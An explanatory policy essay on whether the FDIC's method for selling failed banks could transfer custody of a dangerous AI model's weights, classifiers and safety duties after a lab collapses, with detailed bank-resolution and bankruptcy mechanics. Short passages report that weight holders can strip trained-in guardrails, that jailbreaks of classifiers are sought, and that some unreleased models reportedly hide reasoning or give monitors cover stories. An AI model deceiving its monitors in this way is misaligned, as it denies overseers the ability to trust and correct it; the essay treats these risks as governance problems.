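# Could the method used to sell failed banks transfer custody of a dangerous AI model after a lab collapses?

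## What would be transferred if an AI lab collapsed?

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and usually sells access to them. If the lab fails, its models will remain, because a trained model is a set of files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model, even if the lab has closed or stopped paying its security staff. What happens to most models is a matter for the lab's creditors, but a few may endanger the public because they could help a user break into computer systems or design a dangerous virus.

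When an insured US bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, usually arranges a purchase-and-assumption. In this kind of sale, a healthy bank buys some or all of the failed bank's assets and takes over some or all of its liabilities, above all its deposits. Whether a similar sale could move a dangerous model, and the duties of keeping it safe, from a collapsed lab to a new holder depends first on what there is to transfer.

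### The weights and what surrounds them

The main thing to transfer would be the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Baker Donelson, a US law firm that has written on AI bankruptcies, describes them as the parameters that encode a trained model's capabilities. Producing them takes huge amounts of computing, but they can be copied like any other large file. This makes possession less important than custody, which means control over where the weights are stored, who can use them and under what safeguards.

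Every lab has more than one set of weights. Training leaves intermediate versions behind, and these can differ a lot. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), compared two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US lab Anthropic. An early internal version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, a model from the rival lab OpenAI. The version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material, produces more sets. Old sets also accumulate at Anthropic, which has committed to preserving its models' weights, a promise that the essay *Model weight preservation* examines.

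One set of weights can also underlie several products with very different levels of risk. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model and differ mainly in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for signs of misuse. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Because the classifiers are separate from the weights, someone who took only the weights would have something like Mythos 5, but without whatever filters Anthropic had kept on that version.

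Labs also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this is weak protection against someone who has the weights. According to Fortune (2026), researchers have shown that an attacker with the weights can always find a way past trained-in guardrails.

The classifiers also need skilled people to maintain them. Over 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's external bug bounty on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic says nobody can rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale, so it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. Catching an attack in that traffic takes people who can recognise one and retune the classifiers afterwards. If a new holder received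 the weights and classifiers without those people, its defences would weaken as new jailbreaks appeared.

The machines matter as much as the people, because a leak of the weights is permanent. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer whose weights leak effectively can't shut down the systems that others build with them. Legal terms do little to fix this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta's openly downloadable models, which military users allegedly adopted although Meta's licence forbade it.

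Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), writing for bankruptcy lawyers, describe an AI system as several interconnected assets that work only together. Baker Donelson's list for a typical AI company includes training and evaluation datasets and the software that trains and serves the model. Anyone who held these could extend the model or build a successor. Some of the assets may belong to others. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, notes that a lab's own code and data often depend on outside infrastructure, datasets and service commitments. Anthropic, for instance, offered Mythos Preview through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own, so a transfer of custody would have to extend to those companies' systems too.

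### What makes a model dangerous

A dangerous model here means one whose theft or unguarded use could cause large-scale harm. Labs already make a similar distinction in their published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes capability thresholds in every policy it covers. These thresholds typically concern a model's potential to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, replicate on its own, or automate AI research. Developers promise to tighten security for the weights and limits on deployment as a model approaches a threshold.

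Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a lab acting on such a judgement. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities. It gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

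Epoch AI found qualified support for Anthropic's claims about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on the model's ability to find flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so more spending may explain much of the jump. On curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*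 reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, which is consistent with the exploit development results.

A seven-month lead is large but temporary. Anthropic went from a restricted model to a public one of the same class, with new safeguards, in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A model that needs close guarding when its lab collapses may be unremarkable a year or two later. This makes custody a smaller problem than guarding the model forever, and it means the risk is greatest in the first weeks and months, when the lab is in disarray.

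Such a lab holds other dangerous things besides the weights. For many of the flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint that proves a document exists without revealing it. If Anthropic had failed that month, it would have left behind a list of ways into other people's software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most of the partners who joined later, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

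The models that matter most in a collapse may be ones that no outsider has seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They described unreleased models at both labs as far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. The article gives no test scores, but there is public evidence of some of this power, because an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Neither company denied the account in its statement to Axios, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

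A model like that may not yet have filters against misuse by customers, because it has no customers. Such filters would also cover only part of the danger. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story, so a new holder would have to worry about the model's own behavior as well as its users'. Weights on a disconnected disk do nothing, so the danger starts when somebody runs them, which a buyer who has paid for them will want to do.

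### How a lab could collapse

The most obvious way for a lab to collapse is to run out of money. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) put 2025 revenues at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, while analysts at J.P. Morgan expected the industry to spend $5 trillion on infrastructure in five years. It cites forecasts that OpenAI would burn cash until 2030 and that Anthropic would make a small profit no sooner than 2029. By March 2026, however, both labs were reporting revenue at a yearly rate of about $19 billion, and Anthropic has since listed on the stock market. If a lab did run out of money, its weights, classifiers and logs would still be intact, but nobody would be paying for the guards or the cloud bill.

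The most likely outcome is an ordinary takeover. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* expects Microsoft to absorb a failing OpenAI, in which case the weights would pass from one large company to another with little disruption. But Ramzanali points out that the big AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another, so the shock that causes a lab to fail may also hit the companies most likely to rescue it. Other commenters on the same post observe that a crash would also make computing power cheap, so a stray copy of the weights would cost less to run just as the money for guarding the weights disappeared.

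A lab could also owe more than it can pay because of a lawsuit or an accident. The business may still have its staff and paying customers, but liability can pass to a buyer with the model. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* warns that the buyer of a model trained on contested data may acquire significant latent liability. Spencer Fane, a law firm, calls the training data and weights of failed AI companies "legally radioactive". If the claim arose from something the model did, the lab's most valuable asset would also have been shown to be dangerous.

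A lab can lose its staff before it runs out of money. During OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, Microsoft was preparing to hire the company's staff, as mentioned in the comments under *A frontier AI company should shut down*. Safety staff may go first, since Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* says that employees keep resigning over the labs' underinvestment in safety. A lab that loses its staff this way still has its weights, machines and perhaps plenty of cash, but nobody who knows why the classifiers have the settings they have. A bank's buyer can read its loan files, but much of what keeps a model safe is probably not written down.

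Closing by choice is the least disruptive route, but nobody has tried it at this scale. *A frontier AI company should shut down* calls for one leading lab to close and announce that it can't make the technology safe, and argues that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would make this legal. The essay doesn't settle what would happen to the weights. A lab that closes while solvent has time to plan and could in principle delete them, though a promise to preserve old models would weigh against that. One commenter expects the US government to demand the weights, the chips and all the research on national security grounds. The author puts the chance of this at about even, but admits to not having thought it through.

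Governments can end a lab's business too. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both. Customers lost access until July 1, but Anthropic kept the weights and survived. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described officials making such decisions through improvised channels, without a clear framework. An order that lasted a year could bankrupt a lab that depended on those models for revenue. The trained staff and the intact system would remain, but nobody would be allowed to sell access to it, and the government would already have views on who should hold it.

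### The comparison with a failed bank

The buyer of a failed bank gets its good assets, such as loans that borrowers are still repaying, and agrees to take on its deposits, so depositors go on as before. In a failed lab, the weights would correspond to the good loans. The safety obligations would correspond to the deposits. These are the duties to secure, monitor, test, restrict and report on the model, whether they come from law, contracts or the lab's own published policy. The method is appealing because the buyer couldn't get the weights without the obligations. But the analogy is weak in at least two places. Depositors know who they are and will complain if their money goes missing, while safety obligations mostly protect people who have never dealt with the lab. Also, a bank that sells a loan no longer has it, but a lab that hands over weights may still have a copy, as may its cloud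 provider or a departing engineer.

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies purchase-and-assumption to the custody of a model. The nearest proposal, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), would turn failed labs into public agencies similar to the national laboratories. It aims to avoid losing a useful public service and doesn't discuss who would guard the weights in the meantime. The Lawfare proposal borrows the industry-run supervision of stockbrokers from finance, but applies it to labs that are still operating. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the labs' own policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Its examples of events without a planned response include a model that copies itself out of the lab, but not a lab that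 goes bankrupt.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns against borrowing too freely from older industries. It reviews the mechanisms that AI governance might adopt from them and identifies where each one fails. Bank supervision stops working at national borders, and product recall fails because nobody can recall model weights. A transfer of custody would therefore have to work before any copy got out. The case for using the bank method has to be pieced together from banking law, bankruptcy law, AI law and the labs' own practice, starting with what the FDIC does when a bank fails.

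## How does a purchase-and-assumption move a failed bank to a new owner?

A failed bank can close on a Friday and reopen under a new owner on Monday, but the FDIC usually starts preparing the sale weeks earlier, while the bank is still open. The February 2025 edition of the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* gives the fullest public description of the process.

The FDIC has two roles in a purchase-and-assumption. As insurer, it guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account. Banks pay for this guarantee through quarterly premiums to the Deposit Insurance Fund. As receiver, the FDIC takes legal control of the failed bank, sells its assets and pays its creditors. The law keeps these roles separate, so the FDIC as insurer can be a creditor of the FDIC as receiver.

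### From the first warning to the bids

The process starts when the authority that chartered the bank, either a state banking department or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. Many banks fail because they slowly run out of capital. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, the authorities generally have to close it within 90 days, and the FDIC uses that time to find a buyer. A run leaves much less time, because the bank has to close as soon as it can't meet withdrawals.

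The FDIC typically sends staff to the bank to explain the process to the board and ask it to let approved bidders inspect the bank on site. The staff also collect records of the bank's deposits, loans, securities, branches, contracts and computer systems, and look for anything that would complicate a sale, such as fraud. Meanwhile, the bank can still try to raise capital or find its own buyer, and the FDIC stops the process if it succeeds.

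Next the FDIC values the assets, usually by hiring outside specialists. They sort the assets into groups such as home loans and commercial property loans, value a sample from each group and extrapolate to the rest. They estimate what the assets would sell for in the current market and how much an owner would lose by holding them to maturity. Sampling works because home loans are much alike. It would work badly for an AI lab, where a single set of weights may account for most of the value and danger.

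The FDIC markets the bank confidentially, since news of the sale could start a run. It draws up a list of possible bidders, mostly healthy banks, based on their size, capital, supervisory ratings and location. Each bidder's regulators must approve before it can take part. When a minority-owned bank is failing, other minority-owned banks get two weeks to consider a bid before anyone else, if time allows. Private investors can bid for a whole bank only if they have enough money and are obtaining a bank charter, but the FDIC may offer them pools of loans.

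News of a bank's trouble can get out anyway. S&P Global reported that a group organising a new bank, Aspira, knew about a troubled bank from their own experience with it. A person familiar with their application said the FDIC had not approached them.

Approved bidders sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to a virtual data room, which holds the bank's records, draft contracts and the auction rules online. The FDIC removes personal and proprietary information and gives every bidder the same material. If there is no time to scan the loan files, it may bring bidders to the bank to read them on paper. If bidders were given a lab's weights to inspect, even the losers would have the model, whereas reading a bank's loan files doesn't give a bidder ownership of the loans.

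Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, reports that nearly all the potential bidders the FDIC has consulted stressed the value of a complete and timely data room for this inspection. Travis Hill, who leads the FDIC, explains in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) that bidders who are unsure what they are buying charge an "uncertainty premium", which the insurance fund ends up paying.

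The auction uses sealed bids, ideally due one to two weeks before the bank closes. A bid typically contains two prices. One is a premium for the deposits, which a buyer may pay because deposits bring customers and a source of funding. The other is for the assets, usually below their value on the failed bank's books. A bidder can make several bids, some for all the deposits and others for only the insured ones. It can also propose a deal that the FDIC hasn't offered, if the FDIC has time to work out the cost.

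### The least-cost test

Federal law (12 U.S.C. § 1823(c)(4)) requires the FDIC to choose the resolution that costs the insurance fund least, even if it would prefer another bidder. The FDIC therefore compares every bid with the others and with the cost of liquidating the bank.

The order of payment determines who bears the failed bank's losses. The receiver covers its own expenses first, and secured creditors get the value of their collateral. The receiver then pays depositors, ahead of general creditors, subordinated creditors and shareholders. When the deposit insurance fund pays insured depositors, it takes over their claims. The fund and the uninsured depositors then share whatever the receiver recovers, in proportion to what each is owed.

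An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a bank has $950 million of deposits, of which $800 million are insured, and that liquidating its assets would raise $800 million after expenses. If the FDIC pays out the insured depositors and liquidates the bank, the fund spends 800 and then claims 800 of the 950 that the bank owes its depositors. The cost to the fund, in millions of dollars, is:

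800 − 800 × 800/950 ≈ 126

The uninsured depositors recover about 84 cents on the dollar and lose about 24 between them.

Now suppose that a healthy bank offers to take all the deposits. It values the assets at 860 and will pay a premium of 10 for the customers. It would be taking on debts of 950 in return for assets worth 860 to it, so the fund has to make up the difference, less the premium:

950 − 860 − 10 = 80

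The sale costs the fund 46 less than a payout, and the uninsured depositors lose nothing. Everyone gains because the buyer values the assets at 60 more than liquidation would raise and pays an additional 10 for the customers.

But the same buyer might offer the same prices for the insured deposits alone. Then 870 would be available to cover the depositors' claims of 950. The fund would lose 800 × 80/950, or about 67, and the uninsured depositors would lose the other 13.

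| Option | Cost to the fund ($ million) | Loss to uninsured depositors ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out insured deposits and liquidate | 126 | 24 |
| Sell with all deposits | 80 | 0 |
| Sell with insured deposits only, at the same prices | 67 | 13 |

If the FDIC received both bids, it would have to choose the one for insured deposits, although that bid is worse for depositors as a whole. To win, the bid for all deposits would have to raise its premium from 10 to about 23 to cover the loss that uninsured depositors would otherwise bear. The test counts only the fund's losses. Anyone who adapted it for AI labs would have to decide whose losses to count, because the people a stolen model could hurt may have no claim on the lab.

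Section 1823(c)(4)(G) contains an exception for a failure that threatens the financial system. The Treasury Secretary can invoke it after consulting the President, if two-thirds of both the FDIC's board and the Federal Reserve's board recommend it. The Secretary invoked it in 2023.

### Closing, reopening and settling up

The winning bidder signs the contract before the bank closes. According to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter in the agency's history of the 2008–2013 crisis, the chartering authority first revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver for the whole bank. The assets and deposits in the sale pass to the buyer only after that, so the buyer deals with the receiver and doesn't need the old shareholders' consent.

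FDIC staff take custody of the premises, records, loans and other assets. They work with the bank's employees to bring the accounts up to date, then divide the balance sheet between the buyer and the receiver. The bank usually reopens under the buyer on the next business day, and depositors can use their accounts as before without filing a claim. This continuity is much of the method's appeal, and it depends on the failed bank's staff and systems working through the weekend.

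A sale made this quickly will contain mistakes, so the FDIC and the buyer spend up to 364 days on what the handbook calls settlement. They correct balances and deal with assets and debts discovered after the closing. The buyer may purchase more assets or return some, and the standard contract typically lets it make the receiver buy back a loan that contains forged or stolen documents. A lab's receiver could not rely on returns to fix a bad transfer, because the buyer could keep a copy of the model.

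Some assets never go to the buyer, including legal claims against the bank's former directors and officers. The receiver pursues those claims, sells the remaining assets and pays creditors as money comes in. Creditors other than depositors get at least 90 days to file their claims, and the receiver has 180 days to decide on each one. If it rejects a claim, the creditor has 60 days to go to court. The receivership ends only when the receiver has dealt with every asset and claim, long after the bank's sale.

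The FDIC handled more than 1,600 bank failures in the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s and kept many of the banks' assets, which proved expensive and complicated to manage. Private investors were reluctant to buy while the government had so much left to sell, because they expected prices to fall. Since then the FDIC has tried to sell assets when a bank fails or soon after, at whatever price the market will pay.

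### What the buyer takes

The FDIC can vary how much of the bank it sells. In a basic purchase-and-assumption, the buyer takes the deposits, cash and easily traded securities, and the receiver keeps most of the loans. The FDIC pays the buyer roughly the difference between the deposits and the assets the buyer takes. According to the FDIC's *Transaction Types*, the basic form is the usual offer when bidders have too little time to inspect the loans. If bidders have more time, the FDIC can also let them bid for pools of similar loans.

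In a whole-bank purchase-and-assumption, the buyer takes nearly all the assets and liabilities as they are, at a discount. This requires less cash and fewer staff from the FDIC, and customers with both loans and deposits can stay with one bank. The FDIC prefers to sell the whole bank to one buyer when it can.

When nobody can tell what the loans are worth, the FDIC may offer a shared-loss agreement, in which it bears part of the future losses on certain assets, up to a limit. In the crisis that began in 2008, buyers accepted 20% or more of these losses, depending on their bids, and the FDIC bore the rest. The buyer manages the loans, but if it bears only a fifth of the losses, it has less reason to prevent them. The FDIC therefore has to check that the buyer manages them properly, and both sides have years of paperwork. A lab's buyer might ask for similar protection against claims it can't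 estimate. But a lender can't lose more than it lent plus the cost of trying to collect, while the harm from a dangerous model has no such limit.

The FDIC can also sell a failed bank to several acquirers. In what it calls the multiple deposit acquirer strategy, bidders can bid on the whole bank, individual branches or groups of branches. This is feasible only if the bank's deposit and loan systems can be separated easily and there is enough time. In an alliance bid, two or more bidders bid jointly, and each takes the deposits, branches or lines of business it wants. These arrangements attract bidders who couldn't manage the whole bank. They would suit an AI lab poorly if splitting the lab separated the weights from the classifiers and the people who maintain them.

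If no bid costs less than liquidation, or none arrives in time, the FDIC pays the insured depositors, generally on the next business day, and liquidates the assets. It can pay them directly, pay another bank to do it, or open a temporary bank with limited powers, called a Deposit Insurance National Bank, which gives depositors time to move their accounts.

The FDIC uses a bridge bank when it wants to keep a failed bank's business running but needs more time to sell it. The OCC charters a temporary bank, and the FDIC decides which assets and deposits to move into it. The FDIC removes the failed bank's board and the executives who contributed to the failure, and appoints replacements. Under section 1821(n)(9), it can run the bridge bank for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. Before setting up the bridge bank, the FDIC has to calculate whether doing so will cost its insurance fund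 less than liquidation.

The main weakness of a bridge bank is that customers can keep leaving. Hill compares such a bank to a melting ice cube and cites IndyMac, a California bank that failed in 2008. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion from its temporary successor in the first two weeks. A lab under temporary public control might also lose engineers, but its weights would keep their value as long as they stayed secret and no better model came out.

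### The receiver's powers

The FDIC can sell a failed bank in a weekend partly because it doesn't need every creditor, landlord and supplier to agree. Section 1821(d)(2)(G) lets the receiver transfer the bank's assets and liabilities without the consent of any court, agency or party to a contract. Several other powers prevent people who dealt with the bank from delaying the transfer or breaking up the business.

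One of these is the power to repudiate contracts, in section 1821(e)(1). The receiver can drop a contract that it finds burdensome if doing so would help wind up the bank in an orderly way. It must decide within a reasonable time, generally 180 days. The other party can claim its direct losses but not lost profits or punitive damages, and must wait with the other creditors for payment. A bank's receiver might well drop an expensive lease. A lab's receiver might also drop a contract for outside safety testing, since it costs money and brings in no revenue. A lab's receiver would therefore need a narrower version of this power. Otherwise, it could cancel the obligations that it was supposed to pass on.

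Many commercial contracts end automatically if one party becomes insolvent, but section 1821(e)(13)(A) generally lets the receiver enforce them anyway. For 90 days, the receiver can also stop other parties from ending contracts or seizing the bank's property because of earlier defaults. These powers could be very useful after a lab collapses, when the weights may be on a cloud provider's machines and the lab may already be behind on its bills.

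Under Section 1823(e), nobody can enforce a side agreement against the FDIC unless the bank properly documented it in its records. A borrower who says that a bank executive secretly promised to forgive the loan still has to repay it. The rule lets the FDIC and the bidders rely on the files when they have no time to interview everyone. If the same rule applied to a lab, a verbal promise to a safety team or an undocumented understanding with a government agency would be unenforceable too. The lab would have to write down its safety obligations long before it failed, or a buyer could escape them.

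Section 1821(j) does the most to make the sale final, because it bars courts from issuing injunctions that stop the receiver from doing its job. A creditor who thinks the FDIC sold an asset too cheaply can claim money later but can't delay the sale. Section 1821(i) limits the receiver's liability on a claim to what the claimant would have received in a liquidation. These rules are harsh on creditors, but they are easier to defend for banks because a delay of a few days could cause a run on another bank. Applying them to AI labs would require a similar justification.

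### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

Two large failures in 2023 show why it matters to find a buyer before a bank closes. At Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, customers withdrew about $42 billion on March 9. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day. The FDIC had no buyer ready, and most of the deposits were above the insurance limit. On March 12 the authorities invoked the exception to the least-cost test to protect all depositors, and the next day the FDIC moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank.

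First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought the bridge bank two weeks later. It took over about $72 billion of assets, at a discount of $16.5 billion, and about $56 billion of the $119 billion of deposits the failed bank had held when it closed. About $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed with the receiver. The FDIC also agreed to bear half of any losses on commercial loans beyond the first $5 billion. It estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $20 billion.

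First Republic, another California bank, failed more slowly. Its depositors also started to leave in March, but it stayed open until May 1, which gave the FDIC time to hold an auction. JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, took over all the deposits and substantially all the assets the day First Republic closed, without a bridge bank. First Republic had about $229 billion of assets and $104 billion of deposits in mid-April. The FDIC agreed to cover 80% of credit losses on home loans for seven years and on commercial loans for five, and lent JPMorgan $50 billion. It estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $13 billion.

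Hill concludes that a bridge bank is generally costly and that the FDIC should aim for a weekend sale. He has a point, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the FDIC uses bridge banks when it can't arrange a sale in time, so they tend to get the banks with the worst runs. The quick sale of First Republic also had a drawback, since it made JPMorgan, already the largest bank, even larger. A limit on any bank's share of national deposits would normally have blocked the purchase, but the limit doesn't apply when the bank being bought has failed.

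The failures also strained the FDIC's finances. The two California banks and New York's Signature Bank, which failed the same March weekend as Silicon Valley Bank, left the receiver owing the Federal Reserve $273 billion, more than twice the size of the insurance fund. The Federal Reserve charged a penalty rate of one percentage point, which cost the fund about $1 billion, and the FDIC took nearly nine months to repay the debt.

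The FDIC was also less prepared than its ninety years of practice and clear legal powers might suggest. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (FDIC OIG, 2024), a report by the agency's inspector general, examined all three failures. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025), the report found that the FDIC had not met its staffing and technology needs and that its divisions had not coordinated well enough.

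### What the FDIC has changed since late 2025

Hill wants more bidders, better information and faster decisions. In October 2025 he called the eligibility rules for bidders too restrictive for large failures. He argued that when there are few possible buyers, the risk of finding none may be greater than the risk that the buyer later gets into trouble. This argument is weaker for a dangerous model, because weights leaked by a careless holder cannot be recovered, whereas the fund can pay depositors again if a bank's buyer fails.

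Hill also described a faster version of the model that the FDIC uses for the least-cost test, which processes bids in hours rather than the days it often took staff before. To help nonbanks such as private equity firms bid, the FDIC has developed a loan programme and a way to qualify them in advance. It planned to start a pilot in January 2026 with firms that had taken part in earlier sales.

At the end of December 2025 the FDIC published eleven sample documents, including purchase-and-assumption agreements, confidentiality agreements and financing terms, and added information for nonbank buyers and alliance bids (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process*, 2025). The contract for a particular sale may differ from the sample, but a bidder's lawyers can now study most of it before any bank is in trouble. Sample contracts are one of the easier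 things to copy for AI labs, since drafting them requires no new powers.

In March 2026 the FDIC withdrew its 2009 policy on private investors buying failed banks. The policy had set higher capital standards for them than for other buyers. It also generally barred them from selling their shares for three years without permission and banned opaque ownership structures, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC Opens Door to Private Equity Acquisitions of Failed Banks* (2026). Investors who bid in alliance with a traditional bank were exempt. The FDIC's *Recission of the Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions* (2026) acknowledges nonbanks took part in the 2023 auctions, but suggests the policy may have limited what they could bid for and kept others away.

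Private investors are still at a disadvantage to banks after the withdrawal. *Nonbanks and Failed Bank Acquisitions* (LaForce, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Paul Hastings, describes it as removing one constraint. Investors still need a charter if they want to take deposits. One route is a shelf charter, a preliminary approval for a new bank that investors keep in reserve until they find a failed bank to buy. A bank lawyer told S&P Global that a nonbank can't currently join the pool of bidders for a failed bank without one. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) add that an investor who gains control of a bank this way has to consider the Bank Holding Company Act, which restricts the other businesses a bank's owner can have.

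Investors have to apply early for deposit insurance. For applications received after August 15, 2026, the FDIC aims to decide on contingent approval within 120 days, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC announces new review process deposit insurance applications*. A bank short of capital normally has to close within 90 days, and a run leaves far less time.

More changes may follow. Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026) reports that in June Hill proposed lower insurance premiums for larger banks that can show they could fill a data room quickly or give the FDIC temporary access to their systems. He also suggested that Congress let the FDIC choose a more expensive resolution when the extra cost is minimal, and expected to open the advance qualification process to more nonbanks later in the year. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution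 Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that on June 25 the FDIC proposed cutting more than half of the required content from the plans that large banks file for their own failure.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, had called for the FDIC to rebuild its ability to carry out resolutions. At the June 25 board meeting, he said that neither this work nor the management of the insurance fund was where it needed to be (Gould 2026, *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*).

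### What makes the method work

The FDIC can sell a failed bank quickly because it is set up before the bank fails. Its powers are already in statute, its staff have closed banks before, and it has contracts it can reuse. The 2023 failures show that even this may not be enough when a large bank collapses in two days. A receiver that Congress or a court had to set up after a lab's collapse would start much further behind, when the weights most needed guarding.

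The FDIC also depends on what examiners learn by inspecting banks while they are open. Examiners use a capital ratio to determine when a bank must close, but a run can force it to close sooner, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Even then, the FDIC knew which agency to call, what kinds of assets to expect and what the bank had reported about them. No comparable ratio shows when a lab is about to lose the ability to guard its models.

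An auction needs bidders who can run what they buy. The US had about 4,500 insured banks when Hill discussed the industry in April 2025, down from about 8,500 in 2008. Many of them could plausibly buy a small failed bank, because they make similar loans under similar rules. The number of plausible buyers falls quickly as the failed bank gets larger, which is how First Republic ended up with JPMorgan. A frontier AI lab would have few plausible buyers from the start.

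The liabilities also have to be clear. A $10,000 deposit is a $10,000 debt for whichever bank takes it over, so bidders can price it and the FDIC can compare their bids. A duty to monitor a model for misuse has no face value. One bidder might plan to spend $5 million a year on it and another $50 million, and the cheaper plan could look like the better bid while leaving the public less safe.

Finally, somebody has to pay the buyer to take on liabilities that exceed the assets. In the worked example, the healthy bank would refuse the deal without the 80 from the fund, however strong the receiver's powers were. Banks have paid premiums into that fund for decades, and the FDIC was able to borrow against future premiums when three large banks failed in two months. AI labs have no such fund, so either the buyer would have to cover the cost of guarding a dangerous model from the model's revenue,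 or a government would have to pay it.

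## What happens to a failed lab's models under bankruptcy law today?

Insured banks can't file for bankruptcy, so the FDIC handles their failures under a separate statute. AI labs have no such statute, so a lab that ran out of money today would probably file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its assets under a judge's supervision. The closest thing to a test of this process is the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, which auctioned its AI models on December 1, 2026.

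### Weights as part of the estate

Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, everything a company owns when it files becomes part of its estate, including model weights stored on a cloud provider's machines. Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property without the court's permission. A cloud provider with unpaid bills therefore can't sell the weights to recover its money. But it can insist on payment for anything it provides after the filing, so a lab without cash would have to borrow. Lenders to bankrupt companies usually demand a claim on the most valuable assets, which here would be the weights.

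Labs protect their weights mainly as trade secrets. Copyright requires a human author, and weights produced by automated training may not have one. A patent can cover a training method but is poorly suited to the weights themselves. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Creditors therefore have a reason to pay for security, since a leak could destroy the asset they hope to sell.

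How much creditors will pay to guard a model depends on the price it could sell for, though, not on how dangerous it is. They would spend little on guarding a model that competitors had overtaken, even if it could still help someone design a virus. They also have no financial reason to care what a buyer does with a model after the sale.

The lab's managers normally stay in charge after a Chapter 11 filing, but they then owe duties to the creditors and have to get good value for the estate. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its board had chosen a court-supervised sale as the best way to maximise value for its stakeholders. Managers don't always have to take the highest price, because the usual standard is the "highest or otherwise better" offer. Courts have sometimes let nonprofit hospitals accept less money from a buyer that would serve patients better. A lab's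 managers could similarly argue that a buyer who would handle the model carefully is the better one, and a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic could make that argument more easily. But creditors who stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars would surely object, and there seems to be no precedent involving a dangerous model.

### What a buyer gets and what it can leave behind

Most companies that sell themselves in Chapter 11 use section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The company usually signs a contract with an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. Others can then outbid it at an auction, and the judge decides whether to approve the result. If the sale satisfies section 363(f), the buyer gets the assets free of earlier claims, and creditors who had a claim on the assets get a claim on the sale money instead.

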